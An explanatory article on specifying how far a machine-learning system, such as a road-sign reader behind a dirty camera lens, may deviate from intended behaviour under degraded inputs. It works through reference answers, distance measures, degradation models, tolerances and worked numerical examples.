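# Specifying how far an AI system may deviate from its intended behaviour when its inputs are degraded

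## What a requirement for degraded inputs has to state

Developers usually test a machine-learning system on examples like those it learned from. Inputs in daily use are often worse because cameras shake, microphones pick up traffic, people mistype and sensors drift. The system's accuracy then tends to fall. For image recognition, *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reported accuracy drops of as much as 30 to 40% between clean and naturally degraded images.

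Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working when its inputs are degraded, but a requirement has to be more specific than that. The intended behaviour of a system is what it should output or do in the true situation, whether or not its input shows that situation clearly. A degraded input is one that noise, loss, corruption or manipulation has altered between the world and the system. A specification is a written, checkable statement of the intended behaviour and how far its authors will let the system deviate from it.

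In a road-sign reader, for example, a camera in a car films the road, and a neural network finds the speed-limit signs and outputs the number on them, which the car shows to the driver. In winter, salt and grit settle on the lens. The intended output for a sign showing 80 is still 80, however much of the sign the dirt hides. The effect of the dirt on performance depends on the software, but it can be large. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reports tests in which simulated dirt on the lens reduced the average detection performance of the benchmark algorithms by more than 50%, shadows by around 16%, and video coding errors by more than 80%.

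### Why nobody can check "the system shall be robust"

Suppose a carmaker's contract with its supplier reads "the sign reader shall be robust to a dirty lens", and the supplier delivers a reader that misreads one sign in eight when the lens is slightly dirty. Neither side can show from the contract whether the reader passes. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, lists "robust" as an unverifiable term, along with "safe", "adequate" and "minimize". According to the checklist, performance values should also have tolerances, and there should be a way to measure whether the product meets them.

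General definitions of robustness are not precise enough for a contract. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) quotes the IEEE's software-engineering glossary, which defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", but this definition provides no scale for measuring that degree. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) also treats robustness as continuous, so a system can only be more or less robust than another. A contract needs both a scale and a cut-off on it, because it must be possible to tell whether the contract has been fulfilled or broken.

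*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), prompted by the EU AI Act's undefined demand for robustness, tries to define the term step by step. It starts with the usual intuition that small changes in the input should cause small changes in the output. This leaves open what "small" means and which output is at issue. The second definition requires performance under some kind of small perturbation to stay similar to performance without it, but does not specify which perturbations, which aspect of performance, or how similar. The answers depend on where the system works and what it is for, so the paper ends up with definitions for particular cases. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which deals with certification, reaches much the same conclusion. It states that the result of a robustness analysis depends strictly on the definitions of "small" and "perturbation",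 which people have to choose.

Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) named quantifying quality requirements as one of their difficulties.

### The five parts

A checkable requirement has to fix a reference, a measure of deviation, a degradation model, a way of summing the results, and a tolerance. Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let $f$ be the system and $x$ a clean input, here a picture taken through a clean lens, so that $f(x)$ is the system's answer to it. Let $x'$ be a degraded version of the same picture. The intended behaviour is $f^*$, and $f^*(x)$ is the right answer in the situation that $x$ shows. Dirt on the lens does not change the sign, so the right answer for $x'$ is still $f^*(x)$. With $d$ for the distance between two outputs and $\tau$ for the tolerance, the requirement for one degraded picture is

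$$d(f(x'), f^*(x)) \le \tau.$$

This formula measures deviation from the truth, but researchers often measure it from the system's own answer on the clean input, $f(x)$. A survey by Zhang and colleagues includes both versions. Its general definition of robustness is a difference in correctness: the probability of a right answer without perturbation minus the probability with it. Its definition of local adversarial robustness requires only that the answer to $x'$ equal the answer to $x$, for every $x'$ within a set distance of $x$. A speed-sign reader that mistakes an 80 for a 60 through both a clean lens and a dirty one has not changed its answer, but it is still 20 km/h off. Neither definition excludes a reader that answers "50" to every picture, because its answers never change and its accuracy never drops. A requirement that uses either definition therefore needs to set a separate minimum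 for performance on clean inputs.

The measure of deviation, $d$, might record only whether an output is right or wrong, or it might measure the error in kilometres per hour, so that reading an 80 sign as 70 is a smaller deviation than reading it as 120. The choice should depend on the system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, where blocking some harmless films is better than letting a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose operator may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. The makers of a sign reader must likewise decide whether it is worse to miss a sign or to report one that isn't there.

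The degradation model is the set, or the probability distribution, of alterations that the requirement covers. "A dirty lens" is too vague to serve as a degradation model, because salt film, mud and grease spoil a picture in different ways, and each can range from invisible to opaque. Severity is the strength of an alteration on a stated scale. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for car cameras. They list what can go wrong with the camera, give each factor two or three states, and remove the combinations that make no sense. This leaves 108 combinations for the six factors that come from using the car, which include contaminants, obstructions and scratches. Each combination becomes the condition attached to a performance requirement. Their sample requirement is that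 the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away, under all the conditions in a given combination.

The form is good because it ties the performance to the conditions in one sentence. The scale is weaker because it records only whether contaminants are present, not how much there is. It also rates a scratch as "low" if AI perception can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection, so a requirement limited to low scratches would be almost true by definition. A severity scale should be based on something measurable on the lens or in the image, independently of how well the system performs. The paper is also a position paper that uses expert judgements for illustration and reports no system tests.

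These three parts answer two questions that Tamponi and colleagues keep separate. The first, "robustness of what", is which performance must stay stable, and the reference and the measure answer it. The second, "robustness to what", is which changes the system must withstand, and the degradation model answers it. They compare two medical studies that tested similar systems against very different changes. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, to detect disease, and both compared the same performance score before and after the change. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and subjected its network to six kinds of deliberate attack. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training on images from a Chinese hospital and testing on American images. If a system passed one of these tests, a hospital would learn almost nothing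 about whether it would pass the other.

The remaining items are the way of summing results and the tolerance. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define the concept through a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes that count, and a tolerance. In their formal version, the target may move by no more than the tolerance for *all* changes in the domain. This is a strict way of summing, because a single bad pattern of dirt breaks the requirement, however rare it is. An average can still enter if the target is performance over many pictures. Zhang and colleagues' difference in correctness is such an average, and it can hide a few bad patterns. Two test teams with the same reader and the same dirty pictures could therefore report opposite verdicts if they sum the results differently, so the list should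 include the way of summing as a separate item.

The tolerance is the largest deviation, or the highest rate of failures, that the specification accepts. It depends on how serious an error would be. Freiesleben and Grote would set a far lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A specification may also set the tolerance by comparison with people, as *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) does.

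### A real requirement, part by part

EU law requires new cars, buses and lorries to have intelligent speed assistance, a system that tells drivers the speed limit and either warns them or slows the vehicle when they exceed it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) contains the technical rules, which include a requirement of each kind. One requires designers to "avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions". No test can show whether they have done this, and "minimise" is one of the words NASA warns against.

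Another point specifies all five parts. The reference is the speed limit that actually applies, and the system's answer is either right or wrong. The results are added up by distance. On a test drive, the system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the route overall and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types (urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads). The tolerance is therefore 10% overall and 20% on any one road type.

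Without the second percentage, a reader that is often wrong in town could still meet the requirement. On a route with a fifth of its length in town, a reader that is right half the time there and always right elsewhere would score 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% overall. It would pass the overall test but fail the urban one.

The degradation model is the least demanding part of the requirement. The 90% figure applies at least when the signs are uncovered and have no significant damage, the camera has an unobstructed view for a second or more, and there is no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. For a blocked camera, the Commission requires a warning light once the system detects the obstruction. A thin film of salt on the lens can cause misreadings but perhaps not set off the warning. It is unclear whether the view through it counts as "unobstructed", because the rules give no severity at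 which a view stops being so.

### Chance, intent and the edge of the domain

Mud lands on a lens regardless of which neural network processes the image, whereas an attacker chooses an alteration because it makes the network fail. Freiesleben and Grote mention a coloured patch that paralysed the visual flow system of self-driving cars when placed in the scene. Many attacks on image classifiers use changes too faint for a person to see.

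Natural and deliberate degradation call for different degradation models. If a sign reader fails on one mud pattern in a hundred thousand, most drivers will never meet that pattern, so a requirement about mud can reasonably limit how often failures occur. But somebody who prints the pattern on a transparent sticker and puts it on the lens produces the failure on every trip, however rare the pattern is in nature. For attacks, the requirement has to state what the attacker can change and by how much, and it has to cover every alteration within that limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues' table of camera problems lists "malicious attacks" as a factor with the states true and false, next to windscreen distortion and power-supply faults. That entry may serve as a reminder, but a tester can't test against it because it puts no bound on the attack. Not every system needs a clause about attacks. A maker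 of self-driving cars has to consider attackers, while an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus may have no reason to.

The other boundary is that of the domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions in which the system is meant to work (car engineers call it the operational design domain). Drenkow and colleagues illustrate it with street signs. Snow is rare in Egypt or Florida, but it does fall there, so a picture of a snowy sign is an unlikely draw from the same source of pictures. Moving the car to another country changes the source, because the signs, symbols and languages are new. They call only the second case a distribution shift, whereas Tamponi and colleagues group noise, weather and shifts together under natural robustness.

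The narrower usage is more helpful for writing a requirement, because the system's obligations differ inside and outside the domain of use. Inside it, the system must give an answer that is correct within the tolerance, even in poor conditions. Outside it, one can usually require only that the system detect this and either report it or hand over to a person. Detection is itself hard, and the practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* listed it among their problems.

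The maker decides which conditions fall within the domain of use, and no measurement can determine this. Drenkow and colleagues point out that the same altered images count as rare cases if the assumed source of images can produce them, and as a distribution shift if it cannot. Leaving dirty lenses out of the domain makes the requirement easier to meet, but drivers will still encounter them.

### Five signs and fifty dirty pictures

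A small invented test is enough to compare ways of scoring a sign reader. It has five clean pictures of speed-limit signs, A to E, and ten copies of each, each degraded by a different pattern of dirt on the lens. For the arithmetic, the ten copies are the whole degradation model and are equally likely. An answer is right if it matches the number on the sign and wrong otherwise.

| Picture | Answer on the clean picture | Degraded copies: right answer | Degraded copies: same wrong answer as on the clean picture | Degraded copies: some other wrong answer |
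|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | right | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| D | right | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| E | wrong | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Picture E shows that the number of failures depends on the reference. The reader gets this picture wrong through a clean lens and repeats the same mistake on seven of the ten dirty copies. All ten copies count as failures if the reference is the correct answer, but only three do if it is the reader's own answer through the clean lens.

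Clean accuracy is the share of correct outputs on undegraded inputs, which here means the share of pictures $x$ with $f(x) = f^*(x)$. The reader has four of the five right, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Zhang and colleagues call this share empirical correctness and use it to estimate the probability of a right answer on future inputs. A real test would need far more than five pictures for that estimate. Clean accuracy uses only the second column of the table, so it would still be 80% if the reader had failed on all fifty dirty copies.

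## Measuring how far the output deviates

To score the answers to the fifty degraded copies, a tester has to decide what each answer should match, which differences are acceptable, and how to quantify the rest.

### What to compare an answer with

Researchers have measured deviation against several reference answers, often without saying which. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of a successful attack by what they compare with $f(x')$, the system's answer on the altered input. Some use the system's answer on the original input, $f(x)$. Others use the correct answer for the original, $f^*(x)$, or for the altered input, $f^*(x')$. All three are the same if the system answered the original correctly and the alteration doesn't change the correct answer, but neither condition holds in general.

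These measures can disagree even for a simple rule. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when two switches are both on and "no" otherwise, and a system has learned this rule perfectly. Both switches are on, then somebody turns one off, and the system's answer changes from "yes" to "no". The new answer matches $f^*(x')$, the correct answer for the new input, but counts as a failure against both $f(x)$ and $f^*(x)$. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of this type and recommend $f^*(x')$ as the default. This is difficult in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, testers usually have no labels for altered inputs.

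For a dirty lens this difficulty disappears, because the label of the clean picture carries over to every dirty copy.

Another possible reference is the best answer that the degraded input permits. If mud hides the first digit and leaves only the 0 visible, no reader can tell a 50 from an 80, and the best answer is the number that is most probable given what remains visible. Measuring from that answer separates the reader's own mistakes from those the mud makes unavoidable. This is useful for comparing designs, but it requires knowing how likely each sign and each dirt pattern is. Both kinds of mistake give the driver a wrong number, so a requirement meant to protect drivers should measure from the sign's true number.

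### Correctness preservation and prediction preservation

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* turns two of these references into formal requirements. Both cover only those image changes that leave human performance unaffected. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean pictures, $P_T$ the distribution of degraded pictures within that range, and $m$ a performance measure such as accuracy. Correctness preservation requires that

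$$m(f, f^*, P_T) \ge m(f, f^*, P),$$

so the system must do at least as well on degraded pictures as on clean ones.

Prediction preservation compares the system with itself. Let $Q$ be a distribution of pairs, each consisting of a clean picture and a degraded version of it. The similarity of the system's answers is

$$s(f, Q) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim Q}\,[d(f(x), f(x'))].$$

If $d$ is 0 for equal answers and 1 for different ones, $s$ is the share of answers that stay the same. A perfect score of 1 may be unattainable, so the paper uses the score on $Q_\varepsilon$, the pairs with the smallest visible change, as its target. The score on $Q_T$, all pairs in the permitted range, must be at least as high: $s(f, Q_T) \ge s(f, Q_\varepsilon)$.

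On the dirty copies of the five signs, the reader gives 10 + 10 + 9 + 6 + 0 = 35 right answers out of 50. Its average degraded accuracy is 70%, which is 10 points below its clean accuracy of 80%, and it fails correctness preservation. It keeps its clean answer on 10 + 10 + 9 + 6 + 7 = 42 copies, or 84%. The example has no barely dirty copies from which to set a target for this figure. If the reader kept all its clean answers on such copies, the target would be 100%, and the reader would miss it by 16 points.

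The difference between 70% and 84% comes entirely from picture E, because prediction preservation counts the seven repeated mistakes as successes. A system can therefore pass by repeating its mistakes. If the reader repeated its mistake on all ten copies, its prediction preservation would rise to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 70%.

Correctness preservation can also miss changes in the answers, because new errors and lucky repairs cancel out. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that makes harmless edits to text, such as a user might make by accident. One of its edits, based on easily confused words, barely changed the net accuracy of any tested language model on a set of multiple-choice questions, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers. This matters a good deal to someone who expects a repeated question to get the same answer, though little to someone who only needs a certain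 share of right answers.

The two requirements also need different data. Correctness preservation needs labels, and prediction preservation needs a clean version of each degraded input. A carmaker with a million unlabelled road pictures can add simulated dirt and count how many predictions change, without labelling any of the pictures. A picture taken through an actually dirty lens usually has no clean version, so the tester can measure only correctness, and someone has to label the picture.

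A small labelled set and a large unlabelled one can together give a lower bound on accuracy under degradation. The labelled set is used to estimate accuracy on clean inputs, and the unlabelled set to estimate how often degradation changes the system's answer. If degradation leaves the correct answer unchanged, the system can be wrong on a degraded input only if it was wrong on the clean one or its answer changed. Degraded accuracy is therefore at least clean accuracy minus the share of changed answers. For the sign reader, this lower bound is 80% − 16% = 64%, and the actual accuracy is 70%.

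### Which changes in the output are acceptable

A sign reader should give the same answer when its input is disturbed, but other systems should respond in other ways. A draft standard on statistical robustness tests for neural networks, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment, distinguishes stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

Stability means that the output does not change under a stated perturbation, so one can test it without labels. For text, for example, one can swap neighbouring letters at random and count how often the output changes.

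In the draft, sensitivity means that the output may change, but only within a set bound. This suits systems that output a number or a confidence. If a film of salt shifts the estimated distance to a pedestrian from 30.0 to 30.4 metres, the system fails a strict stability test but passes a sensitivity test with a bound of one metre. The direction of the change can also matter. One of the draft's examples adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that the system's confidence that the mood is positive does not drop by more than a set amount. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, describes a stricter property of this type, called monotonicity. If two loan applicants differ only in income and the system approves the poorer one, it should approve the richer one too.

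Relevance concerns the reasons for an output. A sign reader might answer "120" because it recognises a motorway, without using the digits. It would then give the same answer however dirty the sign became. Relevance tests estimate which parts of the input influenced the output, and a person judges whether those influences are acceptable. According to the draft, such an analysis is valid for only one input at a time, and generalising from it amplifies the judge's bias, so it is hard to set a pass mark for relevance. A more mechanical approach is to edit the input and check how the output changes. The grading instructions in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) give a model full marks only if both its new answer and its explanation fit the edited picture. This checks the model's stated reasons, which may not be the ones that produced the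 answer.

Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly, and requires that they never enter a forbidden state, such as a collision. The test inputs have to form a coherent sequence because each action affects what the system sees next. Random sampling can miss the few sequences that lead to a forbidden state, and the draft notes that the probability of missing them is hard to assess. It recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the output space is small and there are enough sequences to cover it.

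### Putting a number on the difference

Labels can be scored as right or wrong, and numbers by the size of the error. Boxes drawn around objects need a measure of overlap, usually intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. The distance is one minus this ratio. Suppose the true box around a sign is 40 pixels wide and 40 high, and the system draws its box 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the overlap is 0.6 and the distance 0.4. The same shift on a distant sign of 20 by 20 pixels gives an overlap of 200/600 and a distance of 0.67. A fixed tolerance on overlap therefore allows fewer pixels of error for small and distant objects.

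Sequences of actions are harder to compare. If the intended sequence is "slow, stop, wait, go" and the system does "slow, wait, go", comparing them position by position gives three mismatches, although the system left out only one action. Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, gives 1. But it also gives 1 for leaving out "wait", which may be far less dangerous than leaving out "stop".

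Seshia and colleagues write that "not all misclassifications are equally important". One way to reflect this is to give each pair of true and reported answers its own penalty. Suppose C is a 50 sign, which the reader takes for a 30 on its one failure, and D is an 80 sign, which it takes for a 60 on four copies. E is a 60 sign, which it takes for an 80 on seven copies and for a 50 on three. Suppose the designers set the penalty at 5 for a reported limit that is too high and 1 for one that is too low, because a limit that is too high encourages speeding.

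| Distance | C | D | E | Average over 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Error in km/h | 20 | 80 | 170 | 5.4 |
| Cost | 1 | 4 | 38 | 0.86 |

E accounts for two thirds of the wrong answers but 88% of the weighted error, so a supplier whose contract limits the weighted error would repair E first. Reading a 60 as an 80 is weighted five times as heavily as the reverse, so a specification that uses such weights must state which of the two answers is the reference.

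Some tasks combine several outputs. An object detector, for example, has to find an object and name it. *Reliability Requirements* extends both preservation requirements to such tasks. It proves that if the overall score is the product of the subtask scores, a system that meets the requirement for every subtask also meets it for the whole task, because a product of positive numbers cannot fall if none of its factors falls. The converse does not hold. A detector that scores 0.9 for finding and 0.8 for naming has an overall score of 0.72. If those scores changed to 0.75 and 0.96, the overall score would still be 0.72, so the detector could pass a test of the overall score despite having become much worse at finding objects.

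### Rules for systems that act over time

A car acts on what its camera reports, and an error in one picture may do no harm or may cause a crash. Seshia and colleagues argue that it is very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception, but that engineers can state precisely what the whole car must do. Their example is an automatic emergency brake. They write its rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time:

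$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(x_{\text{car}}, x_{\text{obstacle}}) > \Delta].$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and the arrow means "if … then". The car must stay more than $\Delta$ away from any obstacle while it moves, so a parked car does not break the rule if somebody walks up to it.

A run either satisfies such a rule or violates it, but one can also score by how much. For a simple condition, the margin is the amount by which the measured quantity clears the limit, with a negative value if it falls short. For a rule that must hold at all times, the score of the run is the smallest margin at any step. For something that has to happen at least once, it is the largest. The score for "keep at least 2 m distance", with $g_t$ for the gap at step $t$, is therefore

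$$\rho = \min_t\,(g_t - 2).$$

Suppose a car starts 10 metres from a wall and moves slowly towards it. At each step, it uses a camera to estimate its distance from the wall, subtracts 2 metres, and drives half of the remainder. The table compares a run that has an accurate camera with one in which a dirty lens makes the wall appear 0.8 metres further away than it is.

| Step | Gap, accurate camera (m) | Margin (m) | Gap, dirty lens (m) | Margin (m) |
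|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The accurate run satisfies the rule with a score of 0.5 metres, and the other run violates it by 0.25 metres. A single misreading sends the car only 0.4 metres too far, which is within the 0.5-metre margin. But each step starts where the last one ended, so the errors accumulate, and after successive steps the car is too close by 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 metres. The growth slows because the camera also detects that the wall is nearer, so the car drives less. If the car instead planned all four moves in advance and overshot each by 0.4 metres, it would end up 1.6 metres too close.

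In this example, we can derive a tolerance for the camera from the rule. After five steps, the car is too close by 15/16 of the camera's constant error, so it keeps the rule as long as the error is at most 0.53 metres. This limit holds only for five steps. Even with a perfect camera, the gap keeps shrinking towards 2 metres, so any constant overestimate breaks the rule on a long enough run. The requirement therefore has to include the length of the run. For real systems, Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on a network's inputs from rules for the whole system, but they regard these constraints as a guide to where to look for failures, not as a specification for the network.

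### When the answer should have changed

A constant answer is itself an error if the right answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied inputs $x'$ that lie within a set distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and have a different true answer, but for which $f(x') = f(x)$. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, in contrast to the better-known sensitivity-based ones, where a small change alters the system's answer but not the truth. (This "sensitivity" is a fault, unlike the property in the ISO/IEC draft.)

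The usual distances between pictures do not match what people see. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while faint noise spread over the whole picture can add up to a larger distance without changing the digit. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters a picture's correct label. If developers make a network ignore all changes up to some limit below $\varepsilon^*$, larger harmless changes can still mislead it. If they set the limit above $\varepsilon^*$, the network has to ignore some changes that alter the correct label. A distance that always agreed with human labels would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the recognition task itself.

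Tramèr and colleagues ran tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One network they tested had been mathematically proven to give the right label for at least 87% of the test digits, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 digits within this limit by computer and had people label the results. The network gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the people on only 63%. On digits altered by hand, agreement with the people fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original digit's label was still right after the alteration, which was false for many of the altered digits.

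Later work confirmed the trade-off and found ways to reduce it. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST. After training against ordinary attacks, it resisted 88.9% of them, but its accuracy on invariance-based examples fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training against both gave 79.0% on ordinary attacks and 71.0% on invariance-based examples. They also found that the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues often assigned the wrong labels to the examples it produced, which makes them poor training data. The figures of 63% and 12% do not depend on those labels because people supplied the reference. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) also reports gains on MNIST from training against both.

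Handwritten digits are a narrow basis for a general claim, but ordinary photographs provide similar evidence. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) shows that one can gradually alter a picture until it looks almost identical to a picture of something else, while common networks still give their original answer with nearly the same confidence.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often rely on what is usually true. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures in which an edit had changed the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, counted correctly in 138 of the unedited pictures and gave the same, now incorrect, number for 131 of their edited versions. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same weakness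 in five larger models, which averaged 2.12% accuracy at counting the legs of animals with one extra leg.

Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks step by step until nobody could make out the outlines of objects. Their three models kept the original answer at every step for between 28.7% and 48.1% of the questions. Prediction preservation would count all of these answers as successes. Accuracy also misses the problem, because blur leaves the true answer unchanged and a guess from habit is often right. The model that kept the most answers also lost the least accuracy, 12.4 points against 22.8 and 28.4 for the others. It would look the most robust, but it may have done so because it used the pictures least.

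Text models show the same fault. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six 2025 models programming problems in which they had swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". Only 54% of the resulting programs departed from the solution to the original problem. This figure probably overstates how often the models adapted to the change, because they ran only the original tests, so a broken program also counted as having adapted. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), models likewise applied memorised methods to mathematics problems altered so that the methods no longer worked.

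A specification can include changes to which the system must respond, so that a system cannot pass by ignoring its input. To test a sign reader, testers could put the same mud pattern on two pictures that differ only in the number on the sign, 80 in one and 60 in the other. As long as the digits remain legible, the reader should give the same answer with and without the mud, and different answers for the two signs. The specification needs separate tolerances for how often the mud changes the answer and how often the reader fails to distinguish the signs, since a reader can lower the first rate by ignoring the picture.

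## Describing the degraded inputs the requirement covers

The sign-reader example came with ten ready-made dirt patterns. In a real project, somebody has to decide which dirt patterns the requirement covers and specify them, either as a set of alterations or as a probability distribution over them.

With a set $S(x)$ of alterations of the picture $x$, the requirement is

$$d(f(x'), f^*(x)) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

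A distribution also gives the probability of each alteration. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025), a degraded picture depends on the clean picture $x$, the type of corruption $c$ and a severity $s$ from 1 to 5. A tester can draw the type and severity from a distribution $p$ and apply the matching operation $T_{c,s}$:

$$x' = T_{c,s}(x), \qquad (c,s) \sim p.$$

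The requirement can then limit how often the system fails, or how far it deviates on average.

The choice affects the verdict on the sign reader. Suppose the same ten patterns cover every sign, four of them are mud splashes and six are salt films, and all the failures on pictures C and D involve mud. If the patterns are equally likely, the average degraded accuracy is 70%. If mud makes up a tenth of the dirt, accuracy rises to 97.5% on C and 90% on D, and the average rises to 77.5%. On cars that drive to building sites, where mud might make up 80% of the dirt, accuracy falls to 80% on C and 20% on D, and the average falls to 60%. Under a set requirement, the sign reader fails on C, D and E for all these cars because the set contains the same ten patterns.

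### Distance balls and what they leave out

The simplest sets contain every picture within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Mathematicians call such a set a ball. Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The two most common balls limit the largest change to any pixel and the Euclidean distance:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

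A limit on the largest change to any pixel allows different pictures from a limit on Euclidean distance. In a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a largest change of 0.1 and a Euclidean distance of 3.2. A speck of mud that turns a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels black gives a largest change of 1 and a Euclidean distance of 3. Of these two changes, a limit of 0.1 on the largest change therefore allows only the brightening, and a Euclidean limit of 3.1 allows only the speck.

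Balls are popular because one number sets their size and because mathematicians can prove things about them. But many ordinary degradations fall outside any ball of useful size even though the sign is still legible. Fog shifts almost every pixel towards grey. Rotating the camera slightly, or shifting the image by one pixel, turns black pixels white along the edges of the digits. In speech, a lost network packet replaces a stretch of sound with silence. If the software closes the gap, the recording becomes shorter and a sample-by-sample distance is no longer defined.

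The requirement can instead define the set by a physical quantity, such as all rotations up to 10 degrees or all opaque spots covering up to 5% of the lens. This excludes most of the meaningless images in a ball and includes large but harmless changes. People have to choose the set with either method.

### Taking the size from the data

How large should a ball be if nobody knows how strong the noise will be? Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, take the size from the labelled examples. They find the two examples with different labels $y$ that lie closest together and use half the distance between them:

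$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \tfrac{1}{2} \min_{y_i \ne y_j} \text{dist}(x_i, x_j).$$

Balls of this size around examples of different classes don't overlap, so a classifier could in principle classify every example and every noisy copy correctly. Any accuracy it loses to noise of this size is therefore avoidable. The measure is the relative change in accuracy, which is accuracy on the noisy copies minus accuracy on the original examples, divided by accuracy on the original examples.

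Siedel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The two closest pictures from different classes differ by at most 0.212 in any colour value, so $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is half that, 0.106, or 27 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They added random noise up to this limit to the test pictures and averaged the results over 20 training runs. Networks trained without noise classified 91.7% of the clean pictures correctly but 59.3% of the noisy ones, a relative loss of 35%. Networks trained with noise of up to 0.07 classified 88.6% of the clean pictures and 88.3% of the noisy ones correctly, a relative loss of 0.4%. With stronger training noise, the networks did slightly better on noisy pictures than on clean ones. Siedel and colleagues attribute this to misclassified pictures that lie close to the border between two classes, where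 noise can push them to the correct side.

The method gives testers a size they can compute and reproduce, but the networks' accuracy fell gradually as the test noise increased, with no abrupt change at $\varepsilon_{\min}$. The size also varies greatly between datasets. On a simple set of points in two dimensions, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ was only 0.004 and a standard classifier lost 0.13%, so one can't use the two losses to compare the classifiers. A single mislabelled duplicate would reduce $\varepsilon_{\min}$ to zero.

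The argument that the loss is avoidable also has a gap. The balls keep the collected examples apart, but a ball may still contain an uncollected picture that belongs to another class. Tramèr and colleagues found such pictures among handwritten digits.

Most importantly, the distance between classes is unrelated to the noise that a camera produces. Siedel and colleagues themselves recommend testing with the actual corruptions if they are known. For the sign reader, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ would be a poor guide, because even a tiny, crisp black speck changes some pixels by nearly the whole range.

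### From a physical channel to a distribution

To build a distribution of degraded inputs, one lists what can go wrong at each stage of the path from the world to the system. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) divides this path for images into the environment, the sensor and its optics, the processing and compression software, and the transfer to the rest of the system. It records the cause of a degradation separately from its appearance because degradations that look alike can behave differently. For example, defocus blur depends on the lens and the object's distance, motion blur depends on speed and exposure time, and smoothing by the camera's software depends on none of these. A detector that works on images with one of these effects may fail on images with another.

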